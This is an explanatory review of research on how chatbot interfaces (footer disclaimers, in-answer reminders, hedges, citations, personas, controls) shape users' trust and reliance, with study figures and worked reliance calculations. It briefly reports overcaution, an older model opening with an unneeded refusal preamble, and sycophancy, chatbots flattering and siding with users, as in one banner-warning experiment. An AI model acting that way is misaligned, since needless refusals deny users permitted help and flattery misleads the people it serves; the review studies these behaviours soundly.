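# How chatbot interfaces shape trust in answers: disclaimers, hedging, role framing, suggested questions and user controls

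## What in a chatbot's interface affects how people use its answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to write replies to what a user types. Users read these replies in an interface, a screen that also has a name, buttons, links and notices. Few users know how often the model is right on a given subject, so they judge an answer partly by how it reads and partly by what surrounds it. Designers control much of both. They can put a warning under every answer, instruct the model to express uncertainty, give the chatbot a personality, suggest the next question or add a button that stops an answer partway through.

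Researchers who study these choices distinguish trust, an attitude towards the chatbot, from reliance, the behaviour of letting its answer decide what one concludes or does. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one without examining its advice because it agrees with them. Users benefit from appropriate reliance, which means following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance is following the chatbot when it is wrong, and underreliance is setting its answer aside when it is right. If people say they trust a chatbot less after a redesign, that doesn't show whether they now make better use of it.

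### The parts of a chat screen

Suppose a woman has had a headache for three days and opens a chatbot to ask whether she should see a doctor. Before she types anything, she sees a message box and usually a few ready-made prompts, called suggested queries. A newcomer learns from these what sort of request the company expects. She may also take them as examples of what the chatbot does well, although there is no guarantee that it does them well.

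A name near the text box, perhaps with a picture or a line of description, presents the chatbot as a general assistant, a health coach or a character from a film. Researchers call this role framing. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026), which draws on psychology and research on human-computer interaction, argues that human-like cues are central to sustaining trust.

According to *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, people tend to treat a chatbot's correct grammar and smooth conversation as signs of intelligence and reliability, even when the reasoning underneath is shallow. But a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* tells users that "Confidence isn't reliability". Anthropic warns in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* that its chatbot Claude can display quotations that look authoritative but have no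 basis in fact. An answer may also contain a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", which signals doubt about that particular answer.

If the chatbot has searched the web, its answer may include citations. In ChatGPT, a user can select a citation to open the page behind it, or open a Sources panel. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that this panel lists other relevant links alongside the cited ones. A long list therefore does not mean that many pages support the answer. Links make an answer easier to check, but OpenAI cautions that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and see whether it supports the claim.

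Chatbots often show a disclaimer in small print at the bottom of the screen, a general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, worded the same whatever the answer. The second of Microsoft's guidelines for designers of AI products is to make clear how well a system can do what it can do. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat* page illustrates this with a February 2024 screenshot of a chatbot from the company Hugging Face, which shows example prompts, a message box and the notice "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". The illustration is rather weak, because the notice doesn't indicate how well the chatbot performs. A chatbot that gets every second question wrong could carry the same notice as one that gets every thousandth wrong. Microsoft adds that measures against overreliance can backfire and that designers should test them with their actual users.

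Below the answer, the product may suggest more queries, such as "Which painkillers work best for a headache?" That question implies that a painkiller is all the woman needs.

The remaining parts are conversation controls, which let users stop, edit, repeat, delete, limit or leave a conversation. ChatGPT's include "Stop generating" and "Regenerate", according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages*. In Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers, users can edit an earlier message, reload a response and switch between versions to compare them, according to GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025). Comparing versions can show users that the model might have answered differently. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature* (2025) made a similar point about a control that splits a conversation into parallel threads, describing a chatbot as a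 tool that users can rewind and redirect and that has no fixed viewpoint.

Some parts of a chatbot's interface come from the model and others from the product around it. The model writes each answer anew, including any hedges, so the wording can vary with the question. The company sets the name, footer and buttons, which stay the same from one answer to the next. Personas and citations depend on both. A persona usually starts as written instructions from the company, which the model then follows in its prose. For a citation to appear, the model has to attach it and the interface has to display it.

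A company can change a chatbot's interface without changing the model. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (August 2026) reported that ChatGPT's Sources button had sometimes moved from under the answer into a three-dot menu. Checking sources then takes an extra click, even if the answer's text is the same, so anyone who graded only the text would miss the change.

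### From doubt to decision

A user may go through several steps between seeing an answer and acting on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) describe these steps in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on whether people catch plausible but false AI answers. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and the review separates attempting a check from finding the error. Reliance, the last step, is whether the answer affects the user's decision.

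Suppose the chatbot has told the woman that she only needs rest. She wonders whether this is right (scepticism), opens a health service's website (attempted verification), finds that her other symptoms call for urgent care (successful verification) and phones a doctor (no reliance on the wrong answer). The sequence can fail at any step. She may have doubts but be too tired to check, or she may check a page that repeats the mistake. She can also skip steps, for instance by dismissing the answer because she dislikes AI in general, without having found an error. Checking also doesn't prove that she had doubts. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that in everyday chatbot use people check routinely, whatever their level of trust.

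For this reason, a change at one step is poor evidence of a change at the next. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and colleagues (2025) in which warning people in advance about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation still influenced their reasoning about as much as before. If the experimenters had asked only about trust, they could have reported that the warning worked. The inference also fails in the other direction. People who follow a chatbot less after seeing a warning may have checked its answers and caught the errors, or they may simply have begun to ignore it.

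Most studies cannot distinguish between reliance, verification and scepticism. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification, two examine scepticism, and none examines all three. Satisfaction is not a substitute for these measures, because in one of the experiments people who searched with a language model enjoyed the experience more even when they made less accurate decisions.

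The review also notes that users may be sceptical either because they notice a problem in the answer itself, such as a contradiction or an absurd number, or because they know that certain types of answer, such as citations or medical guidance, deserve extra care. General warnings don't direct attention to any particular answer or subject, and the review found their effects to be the weakest and most mixed.

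Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that final results cannot distinguish a person who weighs an answer before accepting it from one who accepts it blindly. Observing how people behave during the task can help to tell them apart. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods in a model's answers and logged how 77 people used it to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who overrelied most tended to skip reading the task at the start and to paste whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over a falsehood but still accepted it, so their scepticism did not reduce their reliance.

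Records of real conversations are realistic but incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users say next but reveal little about their private beliefs or later decisions. The transcript can be the same whether a user believes the whole answer or checks it in a search engine without saying so.

### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that users follow, and underreliance is the share of its right answers that they reject. Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know which answers are right, so most experiments use questions with settled answers, and many deliberately include wrong answers from the chatbot.

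Many experiments also have participants answer every question twice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans a jar held. Participants first answered alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The first answer lets researchers distinguish people who were influenced by the advice from those who already agreed with it, but studies use this information differently. Raees and Papangelis found that of 22 studies, ten judged reliance on all final decisions and ten counted only cases in which the user had at first disagreed with the AI. The other two classified whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. If a participant's first answer was correct and the AI then gave the same one, the case counts as appropriate reliance under the broader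 method but is excluded under the narrower one. Percentages from the two kinds of study are therefore not directly comparable.

For numerical estimates there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the user kept the first estimate, and 1 means that the user adopted the advice completely. The weight measures how far the advice moved someone, but not whether it made the estimate more accurate. For example, suppose two people estimate the number of chickpeas in a jar of 403, one of the two jars that Bo and colleagues used. One guesses 300, receives the advice 500 and settles on 450. The weight is 150/200, or 0.75, and the error shrinks from 103 to 47. The other guesses 380, receives the advice 700 and settles on 620. The weight is again 0.75, but the error grows from 23 to 217.

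The measure can also give extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess, because the denominator is then tiny. One participant went from 600 to 4,480 after the advice 544, which gives −69.3, and Bo and colleagues excluded values that extreme. In their results, the share of trials that count as reliance also depends heavily on the cut-off. It is 79.7% if any movement towards the advice counts, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely.

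Overreliance and underreliance should be considered together, as a simple example shows. An AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user who rejects one of its answers is right half the time. A user who follows 95% of all answers accepts 76 right ones and 19 wrong ones, then gets half of the remaining five right, for a total of 78.5 correct (76 + 2.5). A warning that lowers following to 75% for all answers reduces the total to 72.5, while a cue that lowers following only for wrong answers raises it above 78.5.

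| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 95% | 5% | 78.5 |
| Warning that lowers all following | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 25% | 72.5 |
| Cue that exposes wrong answers | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 5% | 82 |

The warning reduces overreliance by 20 percentage points, but the user ends up with six fewer correct answers. If a study reported only overreliance, the warning would look like an improvement.

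More generally, if the AI is right with probability p, the user alone is right with probability q, and the user follows a share r of the AI's answers regardless of quality, the expected share correct is q + r(p − q). As long as the AI is more accurate than the user, lowering r reduces that share. With the numbers above, following right answers one percentage point less often reduces the share correct by four times as much as following wrong answers one percentage point less often raises it. This assumes that the user does equally well on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and that all mistakes are equally serious. In medicine some mistakes are worse than others, and a warning that prevents one missed emergency might be worth several needless appointments.

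In the top row of the table, the user scores 78.5, while the AI alone would score 80. Of the user's 21.5 expected mistakes, 19 come from following wrong answers, so the usual definition would call this overreliance. Yet a user who cannot tell good answers from bad can score higher only by following the AI even more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction and proposes separating two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The other comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is better than the person from cases where it is worse. The warning in the table changes only how often the user follows the AI. The cue helps the user tell these cases apart, and the person and AI together beat the AI alone only when the cue is present.

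People's accuracy when using an AI depends heavily on how well they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that when an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers they override.

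*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw a model's advice. When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, physicians adopted the advice 34% of the time if it lacked a supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, they resisted the advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation and 35% with one. Supporting citations went with far less underreliance but far more overreliance, so both rates need to be measured. The comparison groups answers by whether a citation supported them, so other differences between those answers may explain part of the gap.

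All these measures work better for questions with one right answer than for conversation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of judgement. For example, a reply to the woman with the headache might name the right illness but misjudge how urgent it is.

### A good model is not enough

The most striking evidence that a model's own accuracy is a poor guide to its users' accuracy also comes from medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom everyday medical scenarios. Participants chose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with one of three models (GPT-4o,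 Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used its normal sources at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

When tested directly on the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one.

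In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, partly because users gave them incomplete information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

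The larger loss came afterwards, when users dropped correct suggestions they had already seen. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were 38.7% correct, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking at random from the model's suggestions. Guo and colleagues would call this a failure of discrimination. The researchers could not have found it without real people. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, and their results across scenarios were unrelated to those of the human participants.

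Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are old. Today's models are far more capable and may well get more out of a vague first message. The researchers leave open whether higher test scores would improve users' results or only widen the gap between the two. They also compared models rather than interfaces, so the experiment cannot show which design would have helped. A few participants did explain what they had relied on, and one had been persuaded because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

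## Do notices that a chatbot can make mistakes change what people do?

A confident answer can persuade people who have little else to judge it by. Companies respond with a notice, which in ChatGPT has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice is easy to add, and a company can show it without knowing which answers are wrong. In two experiments with this exact wording, it had no detectable effect on what people concluded. Reminders written into the answer did somewhat better in two other experiments, but neither result is conclusive.

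### ChatGPT's own wording

The most direct test is a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave each student three short patient cases, each with two possible diagnoses. The student chose one, read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that explained why the other was correct, and could then switch. A randomly selected group also saw a prominently displayed notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

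Students switched in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 means the odds of switching were the same in both groups. Relative to the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval corresponds to switching rates of about 8% to 32% with it. The notice could therefore have halved switching or doubled it, so the word "fail" in the title is too strong. The trial included at most 558 decisions, three per student, and fewer than 90 switches.

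Even a larger trial of the same design couldn't show whether the notice left students better off. The researchers wrote every case to include signs of both diagnoses, so neither staying nor switching was a mistake. Switching rates therefore show how often students took the advice, but not whether they relied on it too much.

The students also took little advice. Their average weight of advice was 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. (With only two diagnoses to choose from, students couldn't move part of the way towards ChatGPT's answer, so this figure is equivalent to the switching rate.) Kıyak and colleagues suggest that these students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that the notice could hardly lower it. That is plausible, but if so, the result may not apply to people who follow most of what a chatbot writes. The notice may have affected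 the students' thinking, if not their choices. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the students who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the others. If the notice had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.059), slightly above the usual 5% threshold.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the same notice with a deliberately misleading article, written by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners end up benefiting everyone. In the first experiment, 603 people in the United States read either this one-sided article or an unrelated one and then rated their agreement with seven statements on the subject. Readers of the misleading article agreed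 more with its claims, and putting the notice after the article did not significantly change that. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 5.8 times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had some effect. The notice didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI-generated information either, but there the ratio was only 1.6, which is inconclusive.

Another group read the advance warning described earlier, a 174-word explanation of how AI systems reproduce human biases and can produce falsehoods. The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly weaken the article's influence. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people who read the warning knew too little economics to find the article's flaws.

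A second experiment, with 620 people, fits this suspicion. The new article contained invented experts and statistics. Its influence was reduced among participants who afterwards read a specific 77-word correction, which called the article's evidence largely incorrect and listed criticisms of the theory. Agreement among people who read both an explanation beforehand and the correction afterwards did not differ significantly from agreement among people who had never seen the false claims. It is uncertain whether the correction works better than the advance explanation, because it did not do significantly better in a direct comparison. A chatbot company also can't attach a correction to an error it hasn't detected.

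### Reminders inside the answer

Bo and colleagues had 400 participants answer law-school logic questions and estimate the contents of jars, and compared plain advice from the model GPT-4o with three altered versions. The first ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the model might lack the full context. The second highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability when generating them, in pink below roughly 61% and in red below roughly 37%. The third left out the final answer, so participants had to work it out from the reasoning.

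The advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong half the time. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The ratio is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, so a value of 1 would mean people couldn't tell the two apart.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio | p-value against plain advice |
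|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | – |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.04 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.2 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.09 |

Both rates moved in the right direction only with the disclaimer. Highlighting and leaving out the answer reduced overreliance more, but may also have led people to ignore more right advice (the drops in following right advice were not significant). This drawback matters more as the AI gets better. If the advice were right in 80% of disagreements and people followed it at the rates in the table, highlighting and leaving out the answer would do more harm than good. People would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's in 62% of disagreements with plain advice, 68% with the disclaimer, 59% with the answer left out and 54% with highlighting.

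The evidence that the disclaimer worked is weak, though. The researchers tested this ratio 12 times: for each of the three interventions, they tested it once on the logic questions and at three cut-offs on the estimates. Only one result was significant at the 5% level, and they did not correct for the number of tests. None of the interventions significantly changed how many logic questions people got right in the end.

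In the jar task, the same disclaimer made people move less towards the advice overall (p = 0.03), but it didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. If moving more than halfway counts as following the advice, they followed good advice 74% of the time with the disclaimer and 80% without it, and bad advice 53% of the time with it and 61% without. Neither difference was significant. Leaving out the final number reduced the use of good advice by more. Participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves and took much longer over the advice, and the share who moved towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%.

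Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI than when they had made the right one. The disclaimer was the only version in which people gained less confidence when they followed wrong advice than when they followed right advice. Highlighting was the least popular version. People who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence.

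*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar reminder with 199 students doing a graded assignment in a database course at a Canadian university. The students first worked alone on a hard question with several possible correct options, then revised their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the researchers instructed the tutor to end every reply by mentioning its limitations and asking the student to be careful about accuracy.

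The tutor was poor at this question, and on average students lost marks by consulting it. Those who saw the reminders lost an average of 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). The students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words rather than 22 (p = 0.03), perhaps because they explained more of the problem or questioned the replies. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, and nobody mentioned the reminders in the written comments. If the effect is real, the reminders changed students' behaviour without a detectable change in their reported attitudes, the reverse of what happened with the advance explanation about AI.

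The tutor mostly gave bad help, so students who ignored it were likely to lose fewer marks. The experiment can't show whether the reminders would also have discouraged students from using good help. The instruction to mention limitations may also have changed the rest of the tutor's replies, so the closing reminder may not have been the only difference between the groups.

### What differed between the experiments

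The best evidence that a general warning can make people more selective comes from accuracy ratings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were true, six contained subtle falsehoods and six contained blatant ones. In one example, the subtle version changed the colour white in the true answer to pale violet, while the blatant version changed it to neon green and mentioned a secret kept by space agencies. Half of the participants saw a tag with each answer, modelled on ChatGPT's 2023 notice: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

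As a warning should, the tag made false answers seem less accurate without significantly lowering the perceived accuracy of true ones. But this selective effect was small, with an effect size of 0.01, compared with 0.59 for the difference between true and false answers. People who saw the tag disliked more answers but did not share significantly fewer. More importantly, Nahar and colleagues had asked everyone to judge accuracy, which is enough to make people look for errors in a way that someone using a chatbot to plan a holiday might not.

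| Experiment | Position of the notice | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | Prominent, with ChatGPT's feedback | Keep or switch an ambiguous diagnosis | No detectable change |
| Spearing and colleagues | After a long article | Rate agreement with its claims | No detectable change |
| Bo and colleagues, logic | Last sentence of short advice | Choose one of five options | More selective (p = 0.04) |
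| Bo and colleagues, jars | Last sentence of short advice | Estimate a number | More cautious, not more selective |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues | End of every reply | Revise an assignment answer | Fewer marks lost (p = 0.06) |
| Nahar and colleagues | Tag with every answer | Rate accuracy | More selective, small effect |

The reminders inside answers also differed from the other notices in wording and timing, so their placement may not be why they worked. ChatGPT's notice is about ChatGPT in general, whereas the disclaimer in the logic experiment asked people to adapt the advice to their problem and gave a reason. People saw that disclaimer after a few sentences of advice and just before they answered, while in the economics experiment a word puzzle separated the notice from the questions. No one has yet put the same words in different places and measured what people do.

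The task is the only factor that an experiment varied while keeping the disclaimer's wording and position fixed. Participants who saw the disclaimer both answered logic questions and estimated the number of jellybeans in photographs of jars. A person who doubts an argument can reread it and look for the gap, but someone who doubts a jellybean estimate can't recount the beans, because many are hidden. The medical students had no error to find, and the readers of the economics article lacked the knowledge to find one. A reminder to check may therefore help only people who can check, although a significant result on one task and a non-significant result on another are weak evidence for this.

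Blanchard and colleagues rank general warnings among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but judge their effects to be weak and mixed. They could base that verdict on only three of the 18 studies in their main table: the trial with medical students, the economics experiments, and the comparison on logic questions and jars. The table does not include the classroom and rating experiments, which are more favourable to warnings. Across all five, the results are still mixed.

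### Why a constant notice may fail

People may not see the footer, which is small and sits away from the text they are reading. This can't explain much of the failure in the medical trial, where the notice was prominent, or in the economics experiment, where it was part of the reading material. Overlooking the notice may matter a great deal in everyday use, but none of these experiments measured whether people noticed it.

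People who do see the notice may stop responding to it over time, which researchers call habituation. The evidence for this comes from other kinds of software. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), which summarises earlier research on security and privacy notifications, reports that most quantitative studies found people dismiss them more often than is desirable. Some researchers attribute this to habituation and others to confusion about what a warning means. Nobody has tested whether people habituate to chatbot disclaimers over time. The medical students saw the notice with three cases, participants in the logic and jar experiment saw their disclaimer at most four times, and the people rating answers saw their tag only 18 times. A regular ChatGPT user may see a disclaimer more often than that in a day. Bo and colleagues warn that their disclaimer might lose its effect with long use, and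 suggest showing such reminders only when error rates are particularly high.

That suggestion would also address a more basic weakness. A notice under every answer gives users no information about which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. If every answer has a notice, an answer with a notice has a 20% chance of being wrong, the same as any answer. If the notice instead appears under only 50 answers, including 18 of the wrong ones, an answer with it has a 36% chance of being wrong (18 of 50) and an answer without it has a 4% chance (2 of 50), so users know which answers to check first. A constant notice can correct someone who believes that chatbots never err, but it gives no new information to someone who already knows that they do.

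How much this weakness contributes to the failures is less certain, because no experiment has compared a constant notice with a selective one. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues (2023) that offers indirect support. In three subject areas, participants who read descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail became better at spotting its errors and relied on it more appropriately.

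But naming the type of error does not always help. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner, but they were about as convinced that they had been in the right and about as willing to apologise or make amends.

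The changes in trust were small, at most 0.18 of a standard deviation. This banner could still have had a slight benefit. The researchers had chosen 0.15 of a standard deviation as the smallest effect of interest, and the confidence intervals extend slightly past it, to 0.19 for people's belief that they had been in the right and 0.17 for their willingness to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations, which they did not test. A warning may change a person's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery works by making the person feel understood, and the banners did not reduce that feeling. People may also accept that others fall for flattery but doubt that they themselves do.

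Some people might read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the chatbot more. Todkar (2026) proposes this in *The Transparency Trap*, but the ratings from its survey of 52 people can't support it. Respondents who saw no disclaimer rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 among those who saw one.

### Warnings are disappearing from the answers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, models were including fewer of them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 health questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as containing a disclaimer if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but did not count a suggestion to see a doctor.

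The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, included none. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its disclaimers were not obviously more common on more dangerous topics. They appeared in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines, such as whether two drugs are safe to combine.

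Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin) and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in 2025, still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and the simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%. These results still show a decline for images, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

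Models that diagnosed the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers. Newer models are both more accurate and less likely to add disclaimers, so the two trends would go together even if neither caused the other, and the correlation doesn't show that companies removed warnings because the models no longer needed them. The researchers note that the companies don't publish enough about their models to explain the decline in disclaimers.

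These findings concern only the text of the answers. The researchers queried the models through APIs, which let programs get answers without the app's screen, so their data would not have included a footer shown in the app. A ChatGPT user could therefore stop seeing "I am not a doctor" in answers but still see the notice about mistakes at the bottom of the screen.

In March 2026, OpenAI promised "fewer disclaimers" and fewer unnecessary refusals in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. Users had complained that the previous version could be overly cautious or preachy. In one example from the announcement, a user asks for help with the flight of an arrow over a very long distance. The older model starts with a long account of what it can't help with, while the new one asks for the weight of the bow, the speed of the arrow and the distance.

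The older model's preamble was about misuse, so it would not have helped anyone judge whether the physics was right. Another example in the same announcement shows that a wrong answer can also come without a caveat. When asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 off-season, the older model confidently described a deal from the year before.

There is a reasonable case for the cut in caveats. Caveats that appear regardless of need lengthen every answer and annoy people. If users get used to them as they do to security notifications, they also learn to skip the few that matter. OpenAI also reports that, on questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance, the new model produces 26.8% fewer hallucinations when it searches the web and 19.7% fewer when it doesn't. If wrong answers fell by 26.8%, users could become up to about 37% more likely to follow each one without following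 more of them overall.

One argument against dropping medical disclaimers is that people may then rely on chatbots more readily. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI. Pataranutaporn thinks that without disclaimers people worry less about false advice and use chatbots more, which companies competing for users may want. Pataranutaporn's research found that people already trust AI too much on health questions. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is.

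Neither side can point to an experiment that removed caveats from a chatbot and followed its users over time. The experiments on disclaimers suggest that companies may be keeping the less useful kind. Companies have kept the footer, although its wording made no detectable difference in either direct test. Warnings within the answer have almost disappeared, and the reminders that showed some promise also appeared there. But those reminders asked users to check the answer against their own situation, while the old warnings said things like "I am not a doctor", so bringing the old warnings back might achieve little. Warnings that express doubt about a particular answer are a separate matter, since they can vary with the risk of error.

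### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

A company may show a disclaimer in the hope of limiting its liability, even if the disclaimer changes nobody's behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues consider this protection limited. Their main example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. A chatbot on the airline's website gave a passenger misleading information about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible, even though correct information was available elsewhere on the website.

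The case counts against the reasoning behind notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is that customers who could have found the right answer by checking should bear the loss if they don't. But the dispute was not about a notice of that kind, so the case doesn't establish what legal effect one would have. It also concerned a company whose chatbot answered questions about its own fares. Another court might treat a general assistant differently, because an assistant that answers a question about someone's headache is not describing its maker's own product.

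Courts in several countries have penalised lawyers who submitted documents containing cases invented by chatbots, and have held the lawyers responsible for failing to check. A public database that Blanchard and colleagues cite had recorded 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Some students in the database course wanted the chatbot to be held responsible instead. One asked for a guarantee that any mistakes in an exam or assignment that came from the tutor would be "on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

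Advertising can also undermine a disclaimer, because a company that promotes its chatbot as reliable gives people a reason to skip the checks its disclaimer recommends. Regulators can act against such advertising. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 because it had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

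## Does an answer that sounds unsure make people more careful?

A hedge can direct people to the answers that most need checking, which a footer shown under every answer can't do. This works only if people respond to hedges and the model hedges in the right places. Experiments suggest that people do respond, but the evidence on whether models hedge in the right places is much less encouraging.

### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

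In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory. Participants could look things up wherever they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

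One group saw the AI's answers without hedges. Two other groups saw a hedge at the start of half the answers, chosen at random. The hedge was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like…"). The fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
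|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last column is not the average of the two before it.)

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrong after seeing a wrong AI answer had agreed with it. People therefore went along with 67% of wrong answers when there were no hedges, 60% with impersonal hedges and 52% with first-person hedges. They accepted right answers about equally often in all three groups. First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy. Impersonal hedges changed both in the same direction, but not significantly. The separate results for right and wrong AI answers are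 weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

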